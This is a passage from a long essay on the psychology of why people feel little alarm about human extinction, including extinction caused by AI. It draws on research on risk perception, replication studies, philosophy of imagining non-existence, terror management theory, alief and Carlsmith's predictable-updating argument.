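Weber explains that people who learn from experience give more weight to recent events. They tend to underestimate a rare event because it usually hasn't happened recently. If it has just happened, they tend to overreact. She suggests that this may partly explain why some parents refuse vaccinations that doctors recommend. The parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure, whereas the doctor remembers thousands of children who were fine. She acknowledges that doctors and parents also differ in other ways, such as whether they have to consider public health.

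Experience makes us more afraid when it includes the bad outcome and less afraid when it doesn't. Our experience can never include human extinction, so a person who judges by experience sees only a long series of days on which humanity survived. That record is as reassuring as possible, but it would look the same however close we had come to disaster. People who rely on experts' descriptions might therefore be more worried than those who rely on experience. However, the choice between card decks involved a few dollars, and a person can give a rare outcome a lot of weight without being frightened of it.

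Experience of smaller disasters might partly make up for this. A person who has been through a deadly pandemic has some idea of what a worse one would be like. On Weber's account, their alarm should be strongest just after the pandemic and fade with time.

### Does distance make things abstract?

Weber also uses construal level theory, which says that we think about distant things more abstractly than about near ones. Distance can mean time, space, how different another person is from us, or how unlikely an event is. For example, we might think of flooding on the coast in 50 years as "environmental change", but if a hurricane is due tomorrow, we think about the windows and the car. Weber suggests that distant dangers fail to alarm us because abstract thoughts lack the concrete details that arouse emotion. Extinction would be a good example, since most people think of it as unlikely and far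 in the future.

Hundreds of experiments have tested the theory, but recent attempts to repeat them have gone badly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's central claim with 11,775 participants recruited by 78 laboratories. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. In the experiment on time, half the participants imagined doing these things tomorrow and half next year.

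According to the theory, those who imagined next year should have chosen more of the abstract descriptions. They did, but only slightly, averaging 9.41 out of 19 against 9.09 for the other group. This is a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effects of distance in space (0.04) and of likelihood (0.03) were even smaller, and neither was clearly different from zero. For social distance, people chose more abstract descriptions for someone similar to themselves, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This seems to have happened because the abstract descriptions also sounded more positive, and the effect disappeared when the researchers took that into account.

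Supporters of the theory defend it in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which criticizes the replication for including many inattentive participants, using poor translations and making some of the distances weak or confusing. The paper also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study, both of which showed an effect of distance in time. Calderon and colleagues had themselves found that about 17% of participants failed a question about the instructions, but excluding these people hardly changed the size of the effects. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that a separate project repeated 20 published studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

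It would therefore be unwise to explain calm about extinction by saying that distance makes it abstract. This doesn't undermine the evidence that people fear a shock more when it is closer, because that evidence doesn't depend on how abstractly they think about the shock. People may still think about extinction abstractly because nobody has seen it. If so, someone who became convinced that it would happen next year might still find it hard to picture.

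### Why a new technology might be especially frightening

Slovic's research on how people perceive risk gives a reason to expect the opposite of calm. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on a list of characteristics, such as whether the danger is new and whether those exposed to it can control it. They found that two factors accounted for much of the pattern in the ratings. Weber describes them as follows:

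- **Dread risk** is high when people feel they have no control over a danger and its consequences could be catastrophic. Nuclear fallout and nerve gas score highly.
- **Unknown risk** is high when a danger is new, hard to detect or poorly understood. Radiation and genetic technology score highly.

An AI system that could kill everyone would presumably score very highly on both, so it ought to frighten people more than cars or ladders do. Broad and Metz's September 2026 article, *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, quotes James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, making this prediction. He says we tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, and that AI causes "huge social concern" because we neither understand it nor feel in control of it.

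A potentially catastrophic hazard doesn't always inspire much dread. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2020), Weber reports that one of her students repeated this kind of study with climate change on the list. Climate change scored far below the average for dread, while the extreme weather it makes worse scored highly. Extinction from AI could also score low, especially among people who have no idea how it would happen. Researchers could test this by including it in the same survey twice, once as "human extinction caused by AI" and once as a detailed story of an engineered virus.

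Some of Slovic's findings conflict with the view that fear needs experience. On that view, a new technology should leave us calm because we have never suffered from it, but if unfamiliar dangers frighten us more because they are new, it should alarm us. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that evolution prepared us to fear snakes and heights easily but not cars, guns and hamburgers, which therefore leave us calm. But most people are also used to cars and hamburgers, so we can't tell from these examples whether people are calm because the danger is modern or because it is familiar.

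Nuclear power is a better test because it is modern and many people fear it, though few have been in a nuclear accident. This is some evidence for Slovic's prediction. But most people who fear nuclear power have seen pictures of Hiroshima or Chernobyl, so they can imagine the danger vividly without having experienced it. A film about hostile machines might do the same for AI. If so, people can fear a danger they haven't experienced, but they may still need images that help them imagine it.

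Slovic found that people dread potential catastrophes, while the bird study suggests that they barely notice the difference between a small number and one a hundred times larger. Both can be true, perhaps because dread jumps when a danger becomes catastrophic and then rises little as the catastrophe grows. A disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everyone might therefore produce much the same feeling.

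The findings on delay can also be reconciled, because Slovic's participants rated hazards, while Breznitz measured heart rates. A danger scores higher on Slovic's "unknown" factor when its harm is delayed, whereas people waiting for a shock are calmer when it is further away. Someone might reasonably consider asbestos more sinister because it kills decades later and still feel no alarm when walking past an old building.

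People might also be calm about a new danger for a long time and then suddenly become alarmed. Loewenstein and colleagues describe public panics in which heavy media coverage of a few vivid cases sharply raises concern, although the danger hasn't suddenly changed. Concern can fall just as quickly. A poll taken during such a panic would seem to support Slovic, while one taken a year earlier would seem to support Weber. The public also seems able to worry about only so much at once, so another crisis might make people think less about AI.

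Slovic's factors also apply much better to going extinct than to being extinct. A person can dread nerve gas because they can imagine breathing it, but they have nothing similar to imagine about the centuries after extinction.

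## Why is non-existence hard to imagine?

Nobody can experience the centuries after human extinction, because no humans would be alive. The time after one's own death raises a similar problem, which philosophers and psychologists have thought about for much longer.

### Watching your own funeral

Sigmund Freud claimed in *Reflections on War and Death* (1915) that we can't imagine our own death, because whenever we try, "we survive ourselves as spectators". Someone who pictures their own funeral, for example, imagines being in the room, where they see the coffin that holds their body, hear the speeches and notice who is crying.

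In *Reflections on War and Death*, Freud argues that the unconscious cannot represent a negative, and so has no place for one's own death. He suggests that much heroism comes from a feeling that "nothing can happen to me". But he also thinks we accept the deaths of strangers and enemies quite readily. If he is right on both points, somebody who tries to imagine everyone dying will leave themselves out.

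Freud's theory of the unconscious is hard to test, but his remark about spectators doesn't depend on it. Lucretius had noticed much the same thing in the first century BC. In *On the Nature of Things*, he describes a man who claims to believe he will feel nothing after death, yet is upset by the thought of wild animals tearing at his corpse. According to Lucretius, the man imagines himself standing beside the body and forgets that there will be no second self to mourn the first. Failing to imagine his own non-existence makes the man more distressed.

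### Does a dead man still love his wife?

The psychologist Jesse Bering looked for the same difficulty in how people talk about someone else who has died. According to the University of Arkansas' *Reading the Minds of the Dead*, he gave 84 people a one-page story about a character's thoughts, feelings and sensations that ended with the character's sudden death. In *Never Say Die*, Bering's own account in Scientific American, the character is Richard, who dies instantly when his car hits a utility pole. Bering asked whether Richard was still thinking about his wife, could still taste his breath mint and wanted to be alive.

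The participants also described their beliefs about the afterlife. Bering was most interested in the "extinctivists", who had said that a person's consciousness ends permanently at death. Even so, 32% of their answers about emotions and desires implied that these continued, as did 36% of their answers about knowledge, memory and belief. One extinctivist found the questions silly and said that of course Richard knows he is dead, because there is no afterlife and Richard can see that now. Extinctivists and agnostics also took twice as long to deny that thoughts and emotions continued as to deny that other states did.

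According to Bering, we imagine being dead by drawing on our own experience. Everyone has had times when they weren't hungry, so it's easy to imagine a dead man who isn't hungry. But nobody has experienced being without consciousness, so we have nothing to draw on when we try to imagine a dead man who has no thoughts.

Bering and David Bjorklund found something similar when they showed 200 children a puppet show in which an alligator eats Baby Mouse. About the mouse's brain, 85% of the youngest children, aged three to five, said it no longer worked. Yet most of them also said he was still hungry or thirsty, felt better or was still angry with his brother. Older children gave fewer answers like these. Bering argues that if children learned from adults that the mind survives death, the idea should become more common with age.

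A much larger study suggests that adults make this mistake less often than Bering's results imply. In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues asked 10,195 people in 24 countries about a grandmother who had just died. Of these, 59% said she still loved her grandson Bill, 42% that she still knew his favourite food, and only 5% that she could still be hungry. But the most common response was that all six states they were asked about had ended. About a quarter of the participants rejected any life after death, and roughly 23% of those said that at least one state continued.

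Even that figure may be too high. Half of the participants read that a priest or other religious figure had told Bill his grandmother was "with God", which made them more likely to say that her mental states continued. "She still loves Bill" may also simply be a kind thing to say. So most people who reject an afterlife can answer consistently. The slower answers in Bering's study suggest that this sometimes takes effort, but they don't show that people fail to understand what death is.

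### From the inside and from the outside

In a 2007 article that Scientific American quotes, the philosopher Shaun Nichols writes that to imagine our own non-existence, we have to imagine that we perceive it or know about it. He rejects Freud's explanation and thinks the difficulty comes from the way imagination works. He claims that this difficulty makes belief in immortality easier to hold, but not that it forces anyone to believe.

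Non-existence is hard to imagine only from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of imagining that you are Napoleon. You can do it from the outside, by imagining a scene in which you are Napoleon, or from the inside, by taking up his point of view. The philosopher Clas Weber argues in *De Se Modal Illusions* that imagining from the inside is extraordinarily free. We can imagine being a beetle, an immaterial soul or a talking teapot. But we can't imagine having no experiences from the inside, because there would be no point of view to take up.

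Weber warns against concluding that whatever we can't imagine from the inside is impossible. If it were, nobody could ever be unconscious, yet all of us often are. He considers someone who imagines having a car accident, going under anaesthetic and waking up after surgery. They imagine the crash and the waking from the inside. For the operation, they either assume that it happened or switch to imagining the surgeons from outside.

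We can treat our own death in the same way. A woman writing her will can easily suppose that she no longer exists. She can also picture her children dividing up the furniture without imagining herself there watching. In *After Death Beliefs Influence Future Time Extension and Simulation of Post-Lifetime Events*, Pershad, Addis and Szpunar (2026) asked people to imagine events after their own lifetimes. Atheists did not imagine themselves in these events even when the task required it. This evidence comes only from a conference abstract, but it counts against Freud's claim that whenever we try to imagine our own death, we survive as spectators.

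Lucretius compared the time after death with the time before birth to argue against fearing death. His comparison also shows that we can imagine a time when we don't exist. Most people can easily picture a street in 1700, although they are as absent from it as they will be from one in 2300.

Weber also thinks we can imagine ceasing to exist from the inside, by letting the imagined stream of experience stop. We can therefore imagine the last moment from the inside, but not the moment after it. Similarly, with human extinction, we can imagine being the last person alive, but not what it is like after that person dies, because no one is left to experience it.

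### An Earth with nobody looking at it

When one person dies, we can imagine the death from the point of view of the people who outlive them. A father can imagine his daughter finding his letters, and feel something of what she would feel. Bering adds that we are used to thinking of absent people as being somewhere else. He pictures a friend walking her poodle in New Orleans while he writes in Belfast, and he thinks we find it hard to stop doing this when a friend dies. After extinction, there would be no daughter to find the letters, and nobody left to imagine the dead as being somewhere else.

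We can picture an empty Earth, even though we are the ones picturing it. The philosopher George Berkeley gave an argument in 1713 that would seem to rule this out. One of his characters claims to be able to conceive of a tree that nobody perceives, and another replies that he is perceiving it in his own mind as he does so. But as Bernard Williams pointed out in the twentieth century, picturing a tree doesn't put me in the picture. A film can show a deserted beach without implying that somebody is standing where the camera would be.

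We picture a world without people whenever we look at a painting of dinosaurs. Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us* (2007) describes in detail what would happen if everyone suddenly vanished. Water would flood New York's subway within days, and forests would eventually cover the suburbs. The book is absorbing but not very frightening. So people can picture the world after extinction in some detail without feeling alarmed.

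One reason may be that a picture of an empty world leaves out what is bad about it. A photograph of an uninhabited island would look the same whether humanity was extinct or merely elsewhere. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described going to meet his friend Pierre in a café and being struck by his absence, because he expected to find him there. The Duke of Wellington was absent too, but that meant nothing to Sartre because he wasn't expecting him. An empty world has nobody left to expect anyone, so someone looking at Weisman's flooded subway will notice the loss only if they think of the commuters who should be there.

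In a Truthdig essay on extinction, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines the universe without us and writes that the thought "hits me in the gut as a great tragedy". Torres seems to imagine our absence by thinking of what would be missing, such as laughter, friendship, music and people looking up at the night sky in wonder, and calls this "incredibly sad". This is one person's report, and it describes sadness, not fear, but it shows that being extinct can produce a strong feeling in somebody who thinks about what would be lost.

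### The dead and the unborn

In *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war, Jonathan Schell (1982) tries to separate this loss from ordinary death. He asks readers to consider two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills most people, but a few million survive and may one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a chemical sterilizes everybody but does no other harm. Nobody dies any sooner, but the population gradually falls to zero.

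Schell called extinction "the second death" because a war that ended humanity would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future generations from being born. He wrote, "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth." His example of the chemical is useful because it leaves out the killing, which most people picture when they think about the end of humanity.

The people who would never be born are much harder to picture than the dead, since they have no names or faces. When most of us think about the year 3000, we have no particular person in mind. But a couple who learn that they can't have children sometimes grieve for a particular child they had long imagined and perhaps even named. That child will never exist either, so non-existence alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

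The German philosopher Günther Anders, who also wrote about nuclear weapons, thought the problem lay in a mismatch between human abilities. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), he argues that we can now produce more than we can imagine or feel. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a few minutes, but nobody can mourn that many. He later called such events "supraliminal", meaning too large for us to respond to, by analogy with subliminal stimuli, which are too small for us to notice.

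Anders's argument is close to what Slovic called psychophysical numbing, but Anders was particularly concerned with things that people have done or made. He offers examples rather than measurements, and it's hard to know whether modern people are any worse at this than Adam Smith's man, who slept soundly after hearing of a distant earthquake. His argument also applies to any large enough massacre, including one that most of humanity survives. So even if he is right, he explains why we feel too little about enormous numbers of victims, but not why we feel so little about a world with nobody in it.

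### Why stories need a survivor

Novelists and film-makers have to work around the difficulty of depicting non-existence, because a story needs characters. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills almost everyone and the narrator's last two companions drown in a storm. He then writes his account knowing that there may be nobody to read it. Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957) follows people in Melbourne who are waiting for radioactive fallout from a war that has already killed everyone in the northern hemisphere. They go to work and plan a garden that they won't live to see. Readers can find this very upsetting, but everything that upsets them happens while the characters are alive.

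Ray Bradbury went further in "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), a story with no living people in it. An automated house goes on cooking breakfast and announcing the date after a nuclear explosion has killed the family, whose silhouettes remain on a burnt outside wall. The story is moving, but Bradbury has to replace the missing people. He gives the house habits and worries, brings the family's dog home to die, and ends with a fire that the house struggles to put out. Readers are sad about the family partly because the house still behaves as if they were there.

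Anders found another solution in a story about Noah. Nobody listens to Noah's warnings about the flood, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes out into the street. When people ask who has died, he says that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." No one will be able to mourn after the flood, so Noah mourns in advance. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the prediction won't come true.

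Fiction can also make extinction seem less serious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) that people think about extinction differently from other tragedies. He observes that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer will calmly discuss the end of humanity, even though that child would die too. Some say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He thinks people react to how an event is described rather than to everything it would involve. The phrase "the end of the world" reminds them of myths, prophecies and films, so they judge it as they would a story.

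Yudkowsky's evidence for the separate mode is mainly remarks he has heard people make. Some of these people may have been joking, or may sincerely believe that a world without people would be better. But researchers could test his explanation. If he is right, people should feel more when they read a list of what extinction includes, such as the death of their own child, than when they read the word "extinction", even if they already know that it includes these things.

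The writer Sam Harris described a similar reaction in a 2016 TED talk on AI. He told his audience that he would describe something terrifying and likely, and that most of them would find it "kind of cool". He said nobody would have enjoyed the talk if he had convinced them that a famine would kill their descendants, but "death by science fiction" is "fun". He admitted that he couldn't produce the right emotional response himself.

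Films probably contribute to this, because viewers who have watched several machine uprisings have learned to associate them with entertainment. But everyone knows that famines happen, whereas many of Harris's listeners may have doubted that machines could kill them. A theatre audience may also enjoy a talk about a danger but feel quite differently when they think about it at home.

### The last generation

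Samuel Scheffler (2013), in *Death and the Afterlife*, describes two situations in which the end of humanity seems distressing. In one, his "doomsday scenario", you will live a long life and die peacefully, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Although the asteroid won't shorten your life, Scheffler expects most people would be deeply dismayed and would lose interest in much of what they now do. A scientist might see little point in looking for a cure for cancer that will take fifty years to find.

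The asteroid would also kill your children and friends, which could explain the dismay. So Scheffler turns to an "infertility scenario" from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). People can no longer have babies, and the youngest are already adults, but nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks people would still be badly shaken. He concludes that we depend on the existence of future strangers far more than we realize, because much of what we do makes sense only if others will carry it on.

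This is a thought experiment, and Scheffler has not shown how real people would react. But at least one reader, the philosopher Agnes Callard, wrote early in the coronavirus pandemic that imagining her sons' generation as the last fills her with "childlike panic", even if the end comes in the gentlest way. Her panic is closer to fear than Torres's sadness is, and it concerns an extinction in which nobody is killed.

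Part of the explanation must be that the infertility scenario includes people who witness the end. We can imagine walking past a closed school or being the youngest person in a hospital ward. Callard's sons would be among the last people, so she has somebody in particular to be afraid for. In the scene Callard admires most in the film version, soldiers and rebels stop shooting in the middle of a gun battle to look at a crying baby. The film shows the end of humanity mostly through people who may be about to escape it.

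We can test how much the witnesses matter by imagining an extinction without them. Suppose that everyone dies painlessly in their sleep tonight, without warning. This is worse than the infertility scenario in at least one respect, because it cuts short 8 billion lives. Yet many people may find it less disturbing to think about, since nobody has to watch the schools close. If so, much of the distress in Scheffler's scenarios comes from imagining what the last people would go through as humanity went extinct.

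However, in the infertility scenario, Scheffler mainly describes the last people's distress that no one will come after them. They aren't in pain or under attack, though some may worry about who will look after them in old age. They are living through the process of going extinct, but their grief is about being extinct. The scenario therefore shows how people might feel strongly about the centuries without humans, provided they do so beforehand, as Noah does in Anders's story. People can only grieve about being extinct beforehand, so the lack of witnesses afterwards doesn't prevent them from grieving now.

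Callard raises a difficulty for Scheffler. Humanity can't last forever, so there will be a last generation. If that generation's lives lose their meaning because nobody follows them, the generation before can no longer rely on its successors to give its own lives meaning, and the loss spreads back to us. Yet most of us know that humanity will end eventually and are not in despair. Scheffler himself discusses a scene from the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy, Alvy Singer, stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh at Alvy, although he is right that everything will end.

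Alvy's case shows that the difficulty of imagining non-existence can't fully explain our calm. A world without people is just as hard to imagine from the inside whether it begins in sixty years or in several billion. If the nearer extinction would dismay us and the distant one makes us laugh, something else must explain the difference. Time is the obvious candidate, but in the nearer case it is also much easier to imagine particular people who would be among the last, such as Callard's sons.

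### How much does the difficulty explain?

The table applies the distinctions between supposing, picturing from the outside and imagining from the inside to different parts of extinction.

| | Can we suppose it? | Can we picture it from the outside? | Can we imagine it from the inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last people dying | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the last moment |
| The Earth afterwards | Yes | Yes | No |
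| The future that extinction would prevent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only part of extinction that people can't imagine from the inside is the Earth afterwards, and this alone probably wouldn't keep anyone calm. People can't imagine their own non-existence from the inside either, and many are terrified of it. Philip Larkin's poem "Aubade" (1977) describes lying awake at four in the morning, afraid of death because he will feel nothing. The Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno, whom Bering quotes, wrote that trying to imagine having no consciousness caused "the most tormenting dizziness". An Epicurean might reply that Larkin and Unamuno were secretly imagining themselves awake in the dark. But if that mistake can make people fear death, it should be able to make them fear extinction too.

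The difference may be that Larkin knew exactly who was going to die. He was attached to his life, and he could think of losing it without imagining what came next. To feel something similar about extinction, we would need to be attached to what it would take away, and much of that is easy to imagine. Clas Weber's point about Napoleon and the teapot applies here, because anybody who can imagine being a teapot can imagine being a woman playing the violin at her sister's wedding in 2300.

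If I imagine a wedding in 2300, I picture people enjoying themselves, which is pleasant. To feel the loss, I then have to suppose that none of it will ever happen, which is more likely to make me feel sadness or longing than alarm. I also have to choose one wedding out of countless possible futures, and I have no idea what people will want or do in 2300, or whether they will still get married. So even a vivid picture of the future may feel too made up.

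People may feel little alarm about the empty centuries after extinction partly because non-existence is hard to imagine. This difficulty explains much less well why they feel so little sorrow about the lost future, because most people have probably never tried to picture that future. When Schubert and colleagues described a wonderful future to participants, far more of them judged extinction uniquely bad, though this result concerns their judgements rather than their feelings. Nor can the difficulty explain calm about the process of going extinct, because anyone who has sat with a dying relative or seen footage of a bombed city can imagine some of it.

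## Is the fear absent, pushed away, or held back by disbelief?

If people can imagine much of what extinction would involve and still feel little about it, something other than a failure of imagination may be keeping them calm. They might find the thought so horrible that they avoid it. They might accept that extinction is possible without really expecting it. Or they might notice that everyone around them is calm and conclude that there is nothing to fear.

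### Pushing the thought away

In 1962 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed more than seventy survivors of the atomic bomb in Hiroshima. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, even though they saw the dead, heard people calling for help and knew what was happening. In *Death in Life* (1968), Lifton called this "psychic closing-off" and, when it lasted, "psychic numbing". He thought it protected survivors from feelings that would have overwhelmed them, although some remained withdrawn for years.

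Lifton later argued that people who live under the threat of nuclear weapons numb themselves in a similar way, because feeling more would be unbearable. Slovic's "psychophysical numbing" is a different idea. It means that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of lives at stake, which can happen without any motive to avoid feeling.

The interviews are good evidence that someone can understand a catastrophe and still feel nothing. But the survivors had just been through something overwhelming, whereas a person who has only read that AI might kill everyone may be calm because nothing has frightened them yet.

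Terror management theory, which psychologists based on the anthropologist Ernest Becker's work, gives avoidance a much larger role. According to the theory, knowing that we will die would terrify us if we had no defences against it. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* describes how these defences are supposed to work. When people consciously think about death, they suppress the thought or deny that they are vulnerable, for example by turning off a news report about the death toll. At other times they rely on self-esteem and on belonging to a culture that will outlast them, which gives them "symbolic immortality".

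If this is right, the thought of extinction should be especially threatening. Someone who copes with the prospect of dying by thinking about their grandchildren, their country or the books they have written can't cope with extinction in the same way, because it would destroy all of these too. People would therefore have a strong motive to avoid thinking about it.

But the evidence for the theory has become much weaker. In the standard experiment, described in *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023), some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short distraction, they all rate essays that praise or criticize their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will defend their culture by preferring the patriotic essay more strongly. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022)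 repeated a 1994 version of this experiment with more than 2,000 participants at 21 laboratories. The difference between the groups was only 0.07 standard deviations and was not clearly different from zero. Advice from the original researchers made no difference to the result. Treger and colleagues also failed to find the effect, although at least one critic of the theory says his laboratory has found it more than a dozen times.

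If people suppress thoughts of death at first, these thoughts should come to mind more easily after a delay, once the suppression has eased. *Registered Replication Report* (2025), with 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories, found that reminders of death do bring death-related thoughts to mind, but that the effect is stronger without a delay, which is the opposite of what suppression should produce.

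These experiments are about one's own death, and the essay ratings measure patriotism, not calm. So their failure removes much of the support for terror management theory, but it doesn't show that nobody avoids thinking about extinction. Some people say they do avoid it. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) writes for other members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom think AI might wipe out humanity within a decade or two. She says horror is the main thing that stops her talking about this. She would rather keep it out of her mind, and she worries about distressing other people.

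Hutchinson took it hard when a friend's spouse was diagnosed with a condition that had a 1% chance of being fatal. Yet she isn't confident that humanity has even a 99% chance of surviving AI powerful enough to transform the world. So by her own estimate, everyone, including her husband and son, may be in more danger than her friend's spouse was.

She doesn't necessarily feel less about the larger danger. Reading a detailed scenario of how AI might develop left her in tears, and she worries that if she stares too hard at the future, "I'll break". She couldn't easily ignore the diagnosis, whereas she can usually keep AI out of her mind. She believes that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of value across the universe for trillions of years, but her strongest feeling is fear that her son won't grow up. We would expect this if fear fits going extinct better than being extinct.

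Hutchinson's essay shows that avoidance can keep a person calm much of the time, but she knows that she is avoiding something. The claim that people who feel nothing are unconsciously avoiding the subject is harder to test. If researchers count distress as evidence of fear and calm as evidence of suppressed fear, no reaction could count against the claim.

Some people also think about extinction often without becoming distressed. Ulf Graf, who lectures on global catastrophes and has a two-year-old son, commented on Hutchinson's essay that he thinks about the danger every day but it doesn't bother him very much. He considers the risk unacceptably high, but reminds himself that his son will more likely than not reach old age. Avoidance can't easily explain this, unless the reminder is itself a way of pushing the fear away.

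### Accepting an argument without expecting its conclusion

Someone can find nothing wrong with an argument and still not expect its conclusion to come true. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), for example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, but on a gut level it seems "fake somehow" to him, and he easily forgets about it.

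Carlsmith had a similar experience with AI. When somebody told him in 2013 that it might be dangerous, he laughed and asked if they meant like in the film *I, Robot*. He later read the arguments and found them strong, but the danger still felt abstract. He could picture burnt cities for nuclear war and hazmat suits for pandemics, but he didn't know what to picture for AI. One night he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where he worked, how to imagine an AI killing them, and the man suggested "whirling knives".

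He met some people who were terrified or depressed, but many others who were convinced intellectually and still instinctively expected normal life to continue. He didn't think these people were protecting their mental health, "or at least, not very consciously".

Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007) offers a way to describe such a conflict. Her main example is the Skywalk, a glass walkway extending 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above its floor. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it. But when they look down, they feel afraid and their bodies get ready to back away. Gendler says they believe they are safe but "alieve" that they are in danger. An alief is an automatic response that links how something looks or seems with a feeling and a readiness to act.

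She argues that this isn't self-deception, because the visitors readily say that the walkway is safe. They aren't doubtful either. Someone who survives Russian roulette is relieved to have been lucky, but nobody leaves a horror film relieved that the monster stayed on the screen. And the visitors haven't forgotten that they are safe, because they can be frightened even while thinking about their safety.

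Gendler's examples are mostly of people responding to a danger they don't believe in. A person who is calm about extinction would be doing the reverse, responding to signs of safety without believing they are safe. Their kitchen looks the same as it did yesterday and the bus is on time, which prompts the feelings and habits of an ordinary day. One of Hutchinson's friends compares his situation to walking over a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but when he looks down the vertigo overwhelms him. Unlike a typical visitor to the Skywalk, he thinks the glass might really break.

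Alief plausibly describes the conflict but doesn't fully explain it. Saying that a calm person alieves that they are safe is close to saying that they respond as if they were safe. We still need to know why their feelings depend more on their surroundings than on their beliefs. Part of the answer may be that the danger is hard to picture, in which case the alief account is compatible with the view that imagination fails.

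The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would question whether the calm person believes in the danger at all. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he describes Juliet, who sincerely says that people of all races are equally intelligent, though her spontaneous reactions suggest otherwise. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), he argues that to fully believe a claim, a person must "walk the walk" as well as sincerely endorse it.

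For Gendler, then, someone who endorses the argument about AI can believe its conclusion while responding as if it were false. For Schwitzgebel, that person may only partly believe it. The difference matters because people sometimes say that a calm person can't really believe in the danger. Even on Schwitzgebel's view, calm alone wouldn't show this. Someone who changed career and moved money out of their pension because of the danger would be acting as a believer would, even if they felt calm. The case for disbelief is much stronger when someone accepts the argument but changes nothing and soon forgets about it.

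### If you will be more worried later, should you be more worried now?

Carlsmith at first thought that his gut feeling of calm might be a reason to doubt the arguments. He came to trust that feeling less after noticing how often he was surprised by things he had expected. He had long predicted that AI systems would improve quickly, but when he tried a new one, some part of him was still shocked that the danger was real. Similarly, soldiers who expect the trenches to be dreadful are shocked when they get there, and people who have always known they will die are shocked by a terminal diagnosis.

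He concludes that if we can foresee becoming more worried about AI, we should become more worried now. The argument relies on a rule of probability. If you reason consistently and trust your future judgement, your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each.

Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a future AI system will be "scary smart". If it is, you expect that you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be:

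0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If you say 10% because nothing around you seems dangerous at the moment, your estimates are inconsistent.

The rule also limits how much more worried you can expect to become. If your estimate today is *p*, and there is a probability *q* that it will rise to *x* times *p*, your average future estimate is at least *q* × *x* × *p*. That average can't be more than *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should therefore think it at most 50% likely that they will ever say 2%, and at most 10% likely that they will ever say 10%. Carlsmith thinks he broke this rule himself when he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and soon afterwards more than doubled it. The same limits apply to someone who is nearly certain that humanity is doomed and might later become more hopeful.

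The inference fails when you know only which way your estimate will probably move. If you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, you can predict that tomorrow's newspaper will make you surer. But you shouldn't raise your estimate today, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

Carlsmith takes another example from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile ahead, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You probably won't see one, in which case your estimate will rise to 10%. Although you can predict this, 8% is correct now because it accounts for the 20% chance that the sign will be there. Similarly, a person who expects powerful AI but thinks it will probably be safe could expect to become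 slightly more worried without making a mistake.

It also fails when your future self will be a worse judge. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that once on board they will think the plane is likely to crash, but this gives them no reason to think so today. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more of it by then, though he says this is a judgement call.

The rule has another limit, which matters more for fear. It applies to estimates of probability, and fear can rise while the probability stays the same. In Breznitz's experiment, people were more aroused when a shock was closer, although they had all been told to expect one. A patient with a 1% chance of dying in surgery next month can be sure of feeling terrified on the morning of the operation, but that doesn't mean the chance is higher than 1%, or that they should be terrified all month. So Carlsmith's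 argument doesn't fully support his hope that we will be "just as scared" now as we expect to be later. Expecting to be afraid later is a reason to worry more now only if that fear will reflect something we have learned about how likely or how bad the danger is.

Carlsmith also warns against taking small probabilities too literally. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say 1 in 10⁵⁰ and then, a second later, 1 in 10⁴⁰. The second estimate is ten billion times higher, though the person has no new evidence, because they made up both numbers. People who tell a pollster that extinction has a 5% chance may also have had no number in mind until they were asked, so we shouldn't expect their feelings to match it.

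### Taking the cue from other people

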